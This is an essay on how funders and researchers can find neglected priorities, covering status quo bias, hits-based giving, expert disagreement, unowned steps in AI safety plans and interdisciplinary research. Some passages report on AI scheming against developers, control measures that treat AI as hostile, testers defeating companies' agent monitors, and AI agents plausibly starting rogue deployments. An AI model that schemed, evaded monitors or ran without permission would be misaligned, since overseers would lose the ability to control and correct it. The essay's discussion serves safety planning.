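He usually advises people who find a forbidden idea to discuss it only with a few trusted friends. This is sensible for a writer who wants to get on with other work, but bad for a new cause, which needs money and staff. It also keeps the idea away from the people most likely to find the flaw in it.

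### The reversal test

People may also defend the present state of affairs just because it already exists, which psychologists call status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers. About 60% of those with a reliable supply preferred to keep it, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and only 6% wanted to switch to the reliable one.

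When someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask them whether reducing it would be good. If they say that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe treatment that would raise everyone's intelligence. Many people expect bad results from this, but hardly anyone wants to lower intelligence, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were already the best.

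There are good answers to the test. Evolution has probably kept the human heart close to its best size relative to the body. The cost of changing can also outweigh the benefit, as it may if the United States adopts the metric system.

Bostrom and Ord add a second thought experiment to account for the trouble of making a change. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people use gene therapy to make up the loss. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. Almost nobody would add more poison to prevent this. Anyone who would refuse to add it must think that the higher level of intelligence is better, and that only the trouble of getting there could count against it.

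The test would have worked less well on AI safety in 2015, when the world was probably spending under $10 million a year on it. Someone who opposed spending more could have passed the test by saying that the right amount was zero, because that answer doesn't defend the status quo. If nobody is spending anything on a cause, there is nothing to cut, so the test doesn't apply. It is more useful for causes that already receive some money, or for policies that governments could tighten or relax.

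### Paying for a search that usually fails

Most inversions will fail, so a funder needs to decide how much failure is acceptable. In 2016 Karnofsky committed Open Philanthropy to "hits-based giving", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. On this reasoning, a grant with a 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives is as good as one certain to save 500. A famous example of such a success is the contraceptive pill. Katharine McCormick paid for much of the early research when the subject was too controversial for most funders.

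Suppose each candidate has a 2% chance of being worth 200 times the cost of examining it, and is otherwise worth nothing. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) If one examination costs 1, then 50 examinations cost 50 and return

50 × 0.02 × 200 = 200

on average. Yet the chance of finding nothing at all is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A funder who gave up after 50 failures would often be abandoning a good method.

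If the chance of a hit is really 0.1%, the same 50 examinations return only 10 on average, an 80% loss instead of a fourfold return, and they find nothing 95% of the time. The search breaks even when the chance is 0.5%.

The funder can't easily tell which situation it is in, because a run of 50 failures is common in both. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still give the 2% rate a 28% chance after those failures. Even with a 2% hit rate, there is a 5% chance of no hits in about 150 attempts.

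This also assumes that the funder recognises every hit. Suppose it misses half of them, wrongly endorses 5% of the worthless candidates, and wastes 20 on each of those before dropping it. The average return falls to 100 and the total cost rises to 99, so almost all of the gain disappears.

Venture capitalists rely on similar calculations, but they eventually find out which companies made money. A philanthropic funder may wait decades to learn whether a cause was a hit, and even then people may disagree. Karnofsky (2016) thinks this kind of philanthropy unavoidably involves many judgement calls. A forum post, *How many hits does hits based giving get*, proposed a study to measure the success rate, on which the whole calculation depends.

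### When experts can be expected to miss something

Whether a candidate's chance is nearer 2% or 0.1% depends partly on how often experts overlook something important. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that this varies with their incentives. If a share price is too low, thousands of traders can make money by noticing, so an amateur who thinks it is too low is probably wrong. In other cases, decision-makers gain little from getting decisions right, or can't tell which advice to trust. Sometimes many people would have to change at once, and nobody benefits from going first.

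Yudkowsky's partner had winter depression that ordinary light boxes didn't relieve. He could find no study of much brighter lighting, so he filled their home with LED bulbs and reported that this seemed to work. One patient is weak evidence that brighter light relieves winter depression, but the case illustrates his broader point that an obvious experiment may go untried if nobody has much to gain from running it.

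Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was then researching biological risks, defended the opposite attitude the same year. He imagined two equally capable people who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. One is 80% sure it is, and the other is 40% sure. An outsider who knew nothing about trees would do best to guess 60%. Lewis thinks the two people should do the same, because neither has a good reason to think the other is the one who is wrong. On most subjects there are experts who know far more than you do, so he thinks you should adopt their view almost entirely.

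Critics often reply that the experts are biased. Lewis asks why the critic would be any less biased. Economists may let politics affect their conclusions, but amateurs interested in economics have political views too, and they know less economics.

He doesn't want everyone to stop thinking, though. He distinguishes how likely an idea seems to you from how likely you should think it is after considering what others believe. A researcher can spend years on an idea that is probably wrong, because people as a group benefit when somebody checks it. He also accepts that some subjects have few experts. Public-health specialists, for example, know a lot about smoking but much less about nicotine on its own.

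Someone following Yudkowsky would ask who could have gained by noticing a candidate priority. If nobody could, the experts' silence is only weak evidence against it, and the searcher can act on the argument for it. Lewis would show the argument to the experts closest to the subject and see whether they changed their minds. If they didn't, he would conclude that the argument was weaker than it seemed.

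People who follow Lewis's approach can be late to accept a correct idea, such as the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed this in the early 1980s, most specialists believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. The evidence eventually persuaded them, but a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics until 1994. Lewis accepts that modest people will be late in such cases, but answers that they also avoid following mavericks who are wrong, and that these outnumber the mavericks who are right.

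The two sides disagree less about examining a candidate than about funding it. Suppose a searcher gives a candidate a 30% chance of being worth 200, while nine equally capable people each give it 1%. Averaging all ten gives 3.9%, so the candidate is worth 7.8 on average. An examination that costs 1 is a bargain on either view. But a full programme that costs 20 needs a 10% chance to break even. The searcher who relies on the argument would pay for it, and the one who averages would not. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

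Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, illustrates modesty with the example of someone doing a calculation in a chamber with too little oxygen. People short of oxygen make mistakes while feeling clear-headed, so anyone who learns about the shortage should trust their answer less. But many capable philosophers reject modesty, so a modest person ought to doubt it too. Christensen thinks it can be rational to keep forming beliefs modestly despite that doubt, but he rejects the popular defence of modesty that modest beliefs will look more accurate to the person who holds them.

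### Telling a sound warning from a crank's

A funder who can't judge an argument can still look at the person making it and at how others respond. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, another former national security official, offer a checklist for this in *Warnings* (2017). They studied disasters that someone had predicted but the people in charge had failed to prevent. For example, Harry Markopolos began telling American regulators in 2000 that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible, but Madoff's fraud didn't collapse until 2008.

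Clarke and Eddy look at the warning, the person giving it, the critics and the people who would have to act. Typically the disaster has never happened before and sounds outlandish. The person giving the warning is a proven expert who works from data and feels responsible for speaking up. They are often anxious and abrasive. Critics may have a professional stake in the accepted view, or demand more certainty than anyone could provide. It is often unclear whose job it is to respond.

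Cranks are also outlandish and abrasive, and they too say that the establishment has a stake in ignoring them. It is more useful to ask whether the person has relevant expertise, whether others can check the data, and whether critics have answered the data. Markopolos did well on all three, and anyone with the right training could repeat his calculations.

The book's candidate for a neglected prophet on AI is Yudkowsky. He has no university degree, and in 2017 his case rested mostly on argument, so he did poorly on the criteria that matter most. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gave a similar warning and did much better on expertise, though he had little more data than Yudkowsky.

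A past success is not enough to make a forecaster reliable either. Clarke and Eddy's examples include Meredith Whitney, a financial analyst who warned in 2007 that Citigroup was short of money. In 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American local governments, but defaults on that scale did not happen.

When sound warnings are rare, most of those that pass even a good checklist can be unsound. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 100 lone warnings is sound, and that the checklist passes 80% of sound warnings and 10% of the others. A warning that passes then has about a 7% chance of being sound. Clarke and Eddy wanted a small White House office to investigate such warnings, which is reasonable at those odds. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a 7% chance easily justifies an examination but not a full programme.

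## Finding the steps in a plan for safe AI that nobody is responsible for

A problem can be neglected even when every expert agrees that it matters, because each assumes that somebody else is dealing with it. A searcher can find such problems without holding any unusual opinions, by going through a plan and checking who is responsible for each step.

The searcher describes a successful outcome, such as a 2035 in which AI systems do most research and people can still correct them. They then ask what must already be true for that to happen, and what must be true before that, until they reach work that somebody could start this year. In a short version of this exercise, one interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts to suppose that the field had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done. Someone working backward is more likely to notice what has to go right than scenario writers, who work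 forward from the present and tend to notice what could go wrong.

For each step, the searcher records who is responsible, roughly how many people work on it, and whether they have the authority and incentive to finish it. A step that nobody is responsible for is a candidate for a neglected priority. The searcher also records the latest useful start date, which is the deadline for the step minus the time it takes. If governments will need a treaty by 2031 and treaties take four years to negotiate (both figures are illustrative), work that starts after 2027 is too late.

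Some steps can wait, because a later AI will do them better. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which will achieve little once AI can do it much faster. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later. A step can't wait if the problem will arrive before an AI that could solve it, or if the opportunity will close first. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, but once one of them has built it, that country will no longer have a reason to sign. Before then, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

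### Why one unowned step matters so much

Suppose a plan has eight independent steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 90% chance of success. The plan then has a 43% chance of success (0.9^8). If nobody is responsible for one of the steps and its chance is only 30%, the plan's chance falls to 14% (0.9^7 × 0.3).

Raising the unowned step from 30% to 60% doubles the plan's chance of success to 29%. Raising one of the other steps from 90% to 95% only moves it from 14.3% to 15.1%. Part of the difference is that the first improvement is much larger, but raising the unowned step by just five points would still bring the plan to 16.7%, about three times the gain. In general, a small improvement to a step with chance p helps the plan in proportion to 1/p, so the weakest step is the best to work on if improvements are equally hard at every step.

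Some steps may take more effort to improve than others. Sometimes nobody is responsible for a step because nobody knows how to do it, and a new organisation might only raise the step's chance of success from 30% to 31%.

The arithmetic is also wrong if one step can substitute for another. Suppose an independent backup could do the weak step's job 70% of the time. Both would fail only 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of the time, so the plan's chance of success would be 38% instead of 14%. Raising the weak step's own chance to 60% would then raise the plan's to only 42%. Steps can also succeed or fail together. If all eight depended on whether the same few company leaders took safety seriously, the plan's chance of success could be as high as that of its weakest step, 30%.

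The weakest step in a plan can be one that many people are responsible for. Many researchers work on alignment, but Anthropic wrote on its alignment blog in 2025 that people were unlikely to understand the problem well enough in time, and even less likely to know that they had succeeded. Anyone looking for neglected steps therefore has to estimate each step's chance of success as well as list who is responsible for it.

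### What published plans leave unassigned

In *The Checklist* (2024), Anthropic's Sam Bowman divided a developer's safety work into three periods: before AI can do every job a person could do remotely, while it roughly can, and after it far surpasses people. Most of the tasks in the first two periods have an obvious owner inside the company. Some teams build safeguards, another looks for flaws in the safety case, and the board makes the final decision.

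The main gap Bowman identified is outside Anthropic. He wanted several respected organisations to judge whether AI systems are safe, and to be so widely trusted that a developer would look suspicious for avoiding them. He called this the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic could not directly address, because a company that created its own judge would have a conflict of interest.

Bowman's last period contains a less obvious gap. He listed no tasks for it, and hoped that legitimate institutions, perhaps ones that nobody had created yet, would by then be making the biggest decisions. One reader objected that he had apparently not considered whether those institutions would be up to the job. That is a lot to ask of Bowman, who was writing about what one company should do, but somebody has to create the institutions.

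Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025. He imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He thought the company must, at a minimum, stop anyone from stealing its models and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers).

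Hobbhahn thought that monitoring what AI systems do, and the reasoning they write down, was cheap and neglected. He said nobody had tried very hard to make it work, and he wanted every AI company to have a full team for it. If models stopped reasoning in readable text, he would rely mainly on "control", which means limiting and checking an AI on the assumption that it is hostile. He wanted each method to back up the other. Each can therefore partly replace the other, so the eight-step arithmetic would exaggerate the harm from neglecting one of them.

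He also complained that companies had not published plans detailed enough for outsiders to criticise, and he invited others to propose better ones. One reader who studied the responses thought people had offered fairly complete plans for control and for interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), but not for alignment itself.

Lukas Finnveden looked for gaps outside alignment. Most of the projects he collected in Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) would be valuable even if alignment were certain to succeed. His favourites included working out how governments and companies should behave if an intelligence explosion looks possible, campaigning for laws against harmful AI persuasion, and turning existing proposals about digital minds into instructions detailed enough for a company to follow. Most of the projects needed more thought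 before anybody could start them.

MacAskill explains in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* why such work attracts few people. Fellowships train a steady supply of AI safety researchers, and some employers offer them starting pay of about $1 million a year, including shares. He calls the supply of new people "almost nonexistent" for many of the areas he considers neglected, such as AI welfare and space governance. But he warns that these areas can't absorb many people yet, because there are few organisations to join. One person who founds an organisation there may be more useful than a hundred who look for jobs. He expects most interested people to take other jobs for now and switch later.

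### AI character and space governance

An AI's character is the set of dispositions its developer gives it, such as whether it flatters people, whom it obeys and what it refuses to do. Work on character is about what target an AI should follow, while alignment research is mostly about how to make it follow one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. The president then orders something that might be unconstitutional. A developer who decides in advance how confident the AI must be before it refuses could make an AI-enabled coup harder, especially if the AI also refuses to help with legal but extreme grabs for power. Settling such questions in advance could also help with treaties, because countries would have less to fear from a rival's AI if they knew how it would behave and could check that its training had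 worked.

Some safety researchers consider the choice of target for an AI's behaviour secondary, because even a good target is useless if nobody can make an AI follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that choosing the target isn't enough, but rightly answer that it still has to be done. However, AI character isn't really a step that nobody is responsible for. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ people to write long, published descriptions of how their models should behave, and a company has full authority over the models it trains. Far fewer people outside the companies study rare, high-stakes cases, and the companies don't have to listen to them.

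Space governance is less clearly important but has a clearer deadline. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that first built industry elsewhere in the Solar System could come to dwarf all the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people could eventually reach about ten billion galaxies. Sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They suspect that settlers could defend a star system more easily than others could attack it, in which case whoever arrived first might keep it forever.

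They suggest an international rule that no mission may leave the Solar System without broad consent, and limits on claiming resources in space that take effect only if, say, the space economy grows to 1% of the Earth's. They expected governments to make major new agreements on space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. If they are right, anyone who wants to add a clause about other stars has to start now.

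Diplomats and space lawyers already work on nearer questions such as asteroid mining, but hardly anyone in the field is considering other star systems. Governments might therefore accept a clause about other star systems without much argument. But the clause would matter only if an intelligence explosion happened, settlement became possible soon afterwards, and a country powerful enough to ignore the treaty still obeyed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if a grab for resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more willing to stop it while they still could. This seems more plausible for the Moon than for a probe that has already left. The argument justifies having a few lawyers draft the clause, but not yet a large programme.

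### Which gaps had owners by late 2026

The table applies the procedure to six steps from these plans. Its entries are rough judgements, and it leaves out how many people work on each step because few of the plans give numbers.

| Step | Responsible | Authority | Incentive | Latest useful start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge companies' safety claims from outside | METR and a few others | Can publish findings but can't block a release | Strong | Under way |
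| Monitor AI agents inside companies | Teams at the companies | Full | Fairly strong, since rogue agents can harm the company too | Under way |
| Build tools for slowing AI development | Scattered researchers | Only governments could make rivals use them | Weak while companies are racing | Years before anyone needs them |
| Work out legal rights for digital minds | Almost nobody | Only legislatures could grant them | Weak | Before AI systems that might be sentient are widespread |
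| Decide how AI should act in rare, high-stakes conflicts | The company that trains each model | Full | Weak, since customers seldom ask | Before officials depend on AI advice |
| Agree on rules for settling other star systems | Nobody found | Only governments | Weak | About now |

Monitoring has progressed the most since Hobbhahn wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI now run systems that watch the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's list of its recent work. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system and reported in March 2026. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and reported in October. This step now has people responsible for it, but the testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, so the work isn't finished.

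A few people at companies now work on AI welfare, but legal rights for digital minds are still an open question. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that almost nobody had tried to think through what legal protections might look like. These protections can't simply copy human ones. For example, if every running copy of an AI had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would gain the most political power.

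Preparation for a pause has partly gone backwards. In 2024, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and Bowman wanted the company to prepare so that a pause would not ruin it. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that employees of AI companies had asked Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. These employees were well placed to know whether their companies were already building such tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

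### Mistakes in looking for owners

Outsiders often can't see work inside companies or governments. Hobbhahn called monitoring neglected but guessed that some companies already used monitors to catch people trying to get round their models' safeguards. *The Checklist* drew on internal discussions at Anthropic that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. MacAskill reports that most analysis by effective altruists happens in person or in private messages and documents. So a searcher should write "nobody found" instead of "nobody", at least until people at several companies and in government have had a chance to correct it. But secret work can still leave a gap, because others can't check it, build on it or take over if it stops.

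A step may also be necessary in one plan but not in others. Hobbhahn was planning for a company that would hardly slow down and a government that would do little. The first commenter pointed out that a plan built around the American government would need quite different steps. Someone would have to explain the risks to senior officials, help the government detect emergencies, and decide what the other companies should do if one got far ahead. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also notes that different strategies make sense depending on how soon AGI arrives.

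Comparing several plans helps with this. Bowman's and Hobbhahn's plans both require outside scrutiny of companies' safety claims and strong protection against model theft. MacAskill and Moorhouse's plan requires somebody to verify that a model follows its developer's description. Outside evaluation is therefore useful in far more futures than rules for settling other stars.

Drawing attention to a gap can do harm. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* on governance, Finnveden recommends making the public case that AI could cause explosive economic growth, but warns that a persuasive case might encourage people to try to achieve that growth first.

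The hardest mistake to notice is assigning a step to an organisation that lacks the authority to carry it out. Once the organisation's name is in the table, the step looks covered, and other people may stop working on it.

### Promised evaluators and working ones

METR used to be in roughly this position. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had tried out informal testing procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Some had given it non-public access and free computing power, but it had no formal agreements with them. Its staff worried that people would wrongly think it officially oversaw the companies, which would discourage others from starting rival organisations. They also thought METR was limited more by the companies' willingness to share information than by its own capacity, so money alone would not have solved the problem.

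METR has since become much closer to the kind of organisation Bowman wanted. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, not just for one model at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first exercise, in February and March 2026. They gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, but could not make these very hard to shut down.

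METR carried out a second exercise between August and October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By August it had also raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It has staff, money and some access, and it publishes what it finds. But companies choose whether to take part, and METR can't stop them from releasing a model. METR is also only one organisation, and Bowman hoped for several.

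Companies typically give other evaluators limited access to models, little technical information and not much time. The European Union's code of practice for AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't make clear what counts as appropriate.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger system in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed law would require qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring the other three sooner. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the American aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

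The commitments that followed in September were weaker. In an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

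These promises do not yet fill the gap in the table. An evaluator counts as working only if its staff have started the job, they have access to the relevant systems, they are free to publish bad news, and somebody is obliged to act on what they find. METR's latest work largely meets the first three conditions. In October and November 2026 it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and the results of the three-week test at OpenAI. The fourth is still unmet, because nobody outside OpenAI seems able to make it fix the vulnerabilities before it releases its next model.

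## Looking between academic disciplines and institutional incentives

Universities, like plans for safe AI, leave some work unassigned. They divide knowledge into disciplines, and a question that draws on several can be left out of all of them.

Suppose a young economist wants to study a question that is half computer science. Economics journals reject the paper because it tests no economic theory, and computer-science journals reject it because it contains no new algorithm. Departments hire people who publish in their own field's journals, so the economist has to choose between the question and a career. A funder's panel may have nobody who can judge the computer-science half of the proposal. No official will step in, because the question isn't part of anyone's job and nobody is blamed for ignoring it.

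Even institutes that study AI put some of this pressure on their staff. In the forum exchange *Why do you think this work has less value*, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative told Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, that the job required "some legible research" that a fair number of others found useful.

### When will advanced AI arrive?

A searcher can turn these obstacles into questions to ask about any neglected topic. The table gives rough judgements for one such topic, forecasting when AI will match people at most work.

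| Question | Around 2010 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which disciplines does an answer need? | Computer science, economics, statistics and the psychology of judgement | The same |
| Who would publish it? | Hardly any leading journal | Some AI journals and conferences, but much of the work appears on organisations' own websites |
| Who would hire someone to do it? | Almost nobody | A few nonprofits and AI companies |
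| Who could judge a grant proposal? | Almost nobody | A small group, many of whom know each other |
| Who would get the blame for having no answer? | Nobody | Still nobody in particular |

Each discipline had part of what was needed. Computer scientists knew what their programs could do but had no training in forecasting. Economists had models of growth, but few considered machines that could replace nearly all workers. Psychologists who studied forecasting preferred questions that would be answered within a few years, so they could score the forecasters.

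The question of when human-level AI would arrive had received some academic attention. In 2011 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a survey of 21 people who had attended a conference on general AI. But when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI the following year, they found that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

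People outside the usual departments did much of the work that followed, often with money from donors worried about AI. Katja Grace helped start the research project AI Impacts in 2014 and ran the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when computers powerful enough to train human-level AI would become affordable. Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, tracks the computing power, data and money that go into AI models.

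These groups have taken up AI forecasting and made it much easier to see how fast AI is improving, but they haven't settled when it will match people. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, says progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

### How funders and journals treat unusual work

Researchers who work across disciplines have long complained that funders are harder on them. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, tested this on all 18,476 proposals submitted to a large Australian grant programme between 2010 and 2014. Applicants chose from 1,238 field codes and gave each one a percentage. Bromham et al. converted the percentages into a score from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even split between very distant fields), with a formula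 ecologists use to measure biodiversity. A project that combines biology with art scores higher than one that combines biochemistry with genetics.

Proposals with higher scores did worse. The fitted curve is

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

which gives about 20.5% for a single field and 14.7% for the widest spread. The pattern held in nearly every field, and it remained after the researchers allowed for the type of university and the number of lead investigators.

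Bromham and colleagues can't tell whether the panels were biased or the proposals were weaker on average. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Gabriele Bammer suggests that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project plans to combine several. Either way, a fall in success rate from 20.5% to 14.7% makes such work harder to fund but far from impossible. The study may miss the worst cases, though, because a question that no field claims may never lead to a proposal.

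Unusual work can take years to attract readers even after it is published. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 research articles from 2001 and listed the journals that each one cited. They counted a pair of journals as new if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both, and gave a new pair more weight if the two journals had little in common. For example, a paper on how the epilepsy drug valproic acid works cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, nine of them new. The paper's discovery also suggested a possible treatment for cancer.

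About 89% of the articles contained no new pair. The table compares them with "highly novel" papers, which scored in the top 1% of their field. The comparison adjusts for differences such as the number of authors and references.

| Outcome | Highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Odds of being in the most-cited 1% after 15 years | 57% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 95% higher |
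| The same, counting only citations from their own field | No clear difference |
| Odds of being in the least-cited 10% instead of the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Impact factor (average citation rate) of the journal | 17% lower |

In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. A hiring committee that looked at recent citations, or asked only specialists in the paper's own field, could easily undervalue a researcher who had written one. Still, most novel papers do not become highly cited, since 57% higher odds of being among the most cited raise a 1% chance to only about 1.6%.

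The main measure also counted a new pair only if another paper used it within three years, so it left out combinations that everyone ignored, the ones a searcher would most like to know about.

Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment at an American medical school, in which Kevin Boudreau and others found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which is evidence against the idea that reviewers mark work down simply because they don't understand it.

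### Counting papers

People often count papers to show that a subject is neglected. Bostrom has pointed out that academics publish far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. But a search for "human extinction" can miss papers on asteroid impacts or nuclear winter that never use the phrase. The comparison also understates the usefulness of dung beetles, which Australia imported to clear away cattle dung in which flies were breeding.

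Similar problems affect counts of AI safety research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports about 45,000 AI safety papers from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The observatory defined the subject very broadly, and the machine-learning model it trained to find papers sometimes included ones that didn't belong. The count also left out companies' unpublished research and papers published only in Chinese.

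ETO's figures show how much the method matters. In the first count, 30% of the papers, or about 13,500, had American authors. In the newer count, for 2019 to 2024, only 11,829 did, or 21% of about 56,000. The field was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American figure. ETO presumably changed how it identifies papers or their authors.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether 2% is too little, because that depends on what the next paper would achieve. It could also hide gaps within the subject, since thousands of papers on making image-recognition systems harder to fool wouldn't help answer a question such as how to verify a treaty on AI. Counts are more informative for a narrow question, especially if a careful search under several names finds nothing.

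### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't release an AI until it was solved. One of his examples is a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release an AI without solving it. Dai expects researchers and funders to overlook illegible problems too, which would leave those problems neglected.

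Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will release a powerful AI as soon as somebody solves a legible problem, and that researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving an illegible one. If the legible problem takes eight years, they have a 57% chance of solving the illegible one before the release. If extra effort solves the legible problem in five years, that chance falls to 41%. He therefore thinks the most valuable work is to make illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

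The argument depends on leaders delaying a release until the legible problems are solved. One reader doubted that they would, and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If the company in the example releases its AI after five years whatever happens, solving the legible problem makes the AI safer without bringing the release forward. Companies do sometimes wait. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months over fears of misuse. Dai answered a similar objection by limiting his claim to problems that would delay a release. With that limit the argument holds, but it may apply to only a small part of safety research.

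Another reader called the model "far too simplified". Dai had felt uneasy when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. The reader replied that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay an AI model over a poor document describing how it should behave, so without Carlsmith's help dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with worse instructions. The reader also thought that the best time to work on a problem is often when it has become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it.

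Work on legible problems can also prepare researchers for later ones. Dai himself raises the objection, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. One reader worried instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The reader's main example was training models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

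Dai had avoided giving examples of illegible problems because most readers would probably dismiss them, but after several people asked, he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes AI systems manipulating people, power over space colonies corrupting whoever holds it, and the possibility that human morality is largely a by-product of competition for status. Dai doubted that anyone could make all of these clear to the right people, so he suggested persuading leaders instead that there are probably important problems they can't see. This is good advice for irreversible decisions, but it gives leaders no way to judge when they have waited long enough.

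### Gaps that are empty for a good reason

One of Dai's readers wanted people to publish lists of neglected alignment problems but suspected that many of the entries would be "neglected for good reason". Academics look for open questions they can answer, so if a question has gone unstudied for decades, perhaps people looked at it and found no way to begin, or noticed that it was confused.

The danger from asteroids was worth studying, but it fell between geology and astronomy. In the first half of the twentieth century, many geologists thought the Earth's craters were volcanic, and few astronomers cared about small rocks passing nearby. In 1960 the geologist Eugene Shoemaker and two colleagues reported that a crater in Arizona contained a mineral that forms only under enormous pressure, which was strong evidence of an impact. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist,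 and two chemists examined clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. It contained far more iridium than normal, a metal that is rarer in the Earth's crust than in asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and in 2011 it reported that it had done so. None of those it found was on course to hit the Earth within the next century.

Memetics, which lay between biology, psychology and anthropology, produced little. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that tunes, catchphrases and beliefs spread by copying, as genes do, and he called them memes. Supporters of the idea started an online journal in 1997, but it closed in 2005. In its last issue, Bruce Edmonds argued that the comparison with genes had explained almost nothing that people couldn't explain without it. Researchers had never agreed on what a single meme was, so they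 couldn't count memes. Others who studied cultural change without relying on the comparison with genes did much better.

These cases suggest some signs to look for, though two examples can't show how reliable the signs are:

- Somebody can name an observation that would answer part of the question. The Alvarez team could measure iridium, but nobody could measure a meme.
- People outside the original group can check the results and build on them. Other laboratories soon found the same iridium layer around the world.
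- Earlier researchers left because they ran out of money or jobs, and they were still getting results when they stopped.
- A journal or a grant would remove the main obstacle. Memetics had a journal and still stalled.

AI forecasting passes most of these tests, because anyone can check a measured trend and short-term predictions can be scored. Dai's problems vary. Researchers can already run experiments on whether AI systems manipulate people, so that gap looks worth filling. It is much harder to say what observation would show that human morality is a by-product of status games. A funder could pay a philosopher for six months to work out what would count as progress before deciding on a larger programme.

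A question that fails these tests can pass them years later. Astronomers once searched for asteroids by comparing photographs by eye, and a thorough survey became practical only with electronic cameras and computers. A question abandoned because nobody could measure the right thing is worth asking again when a new instrument appears.

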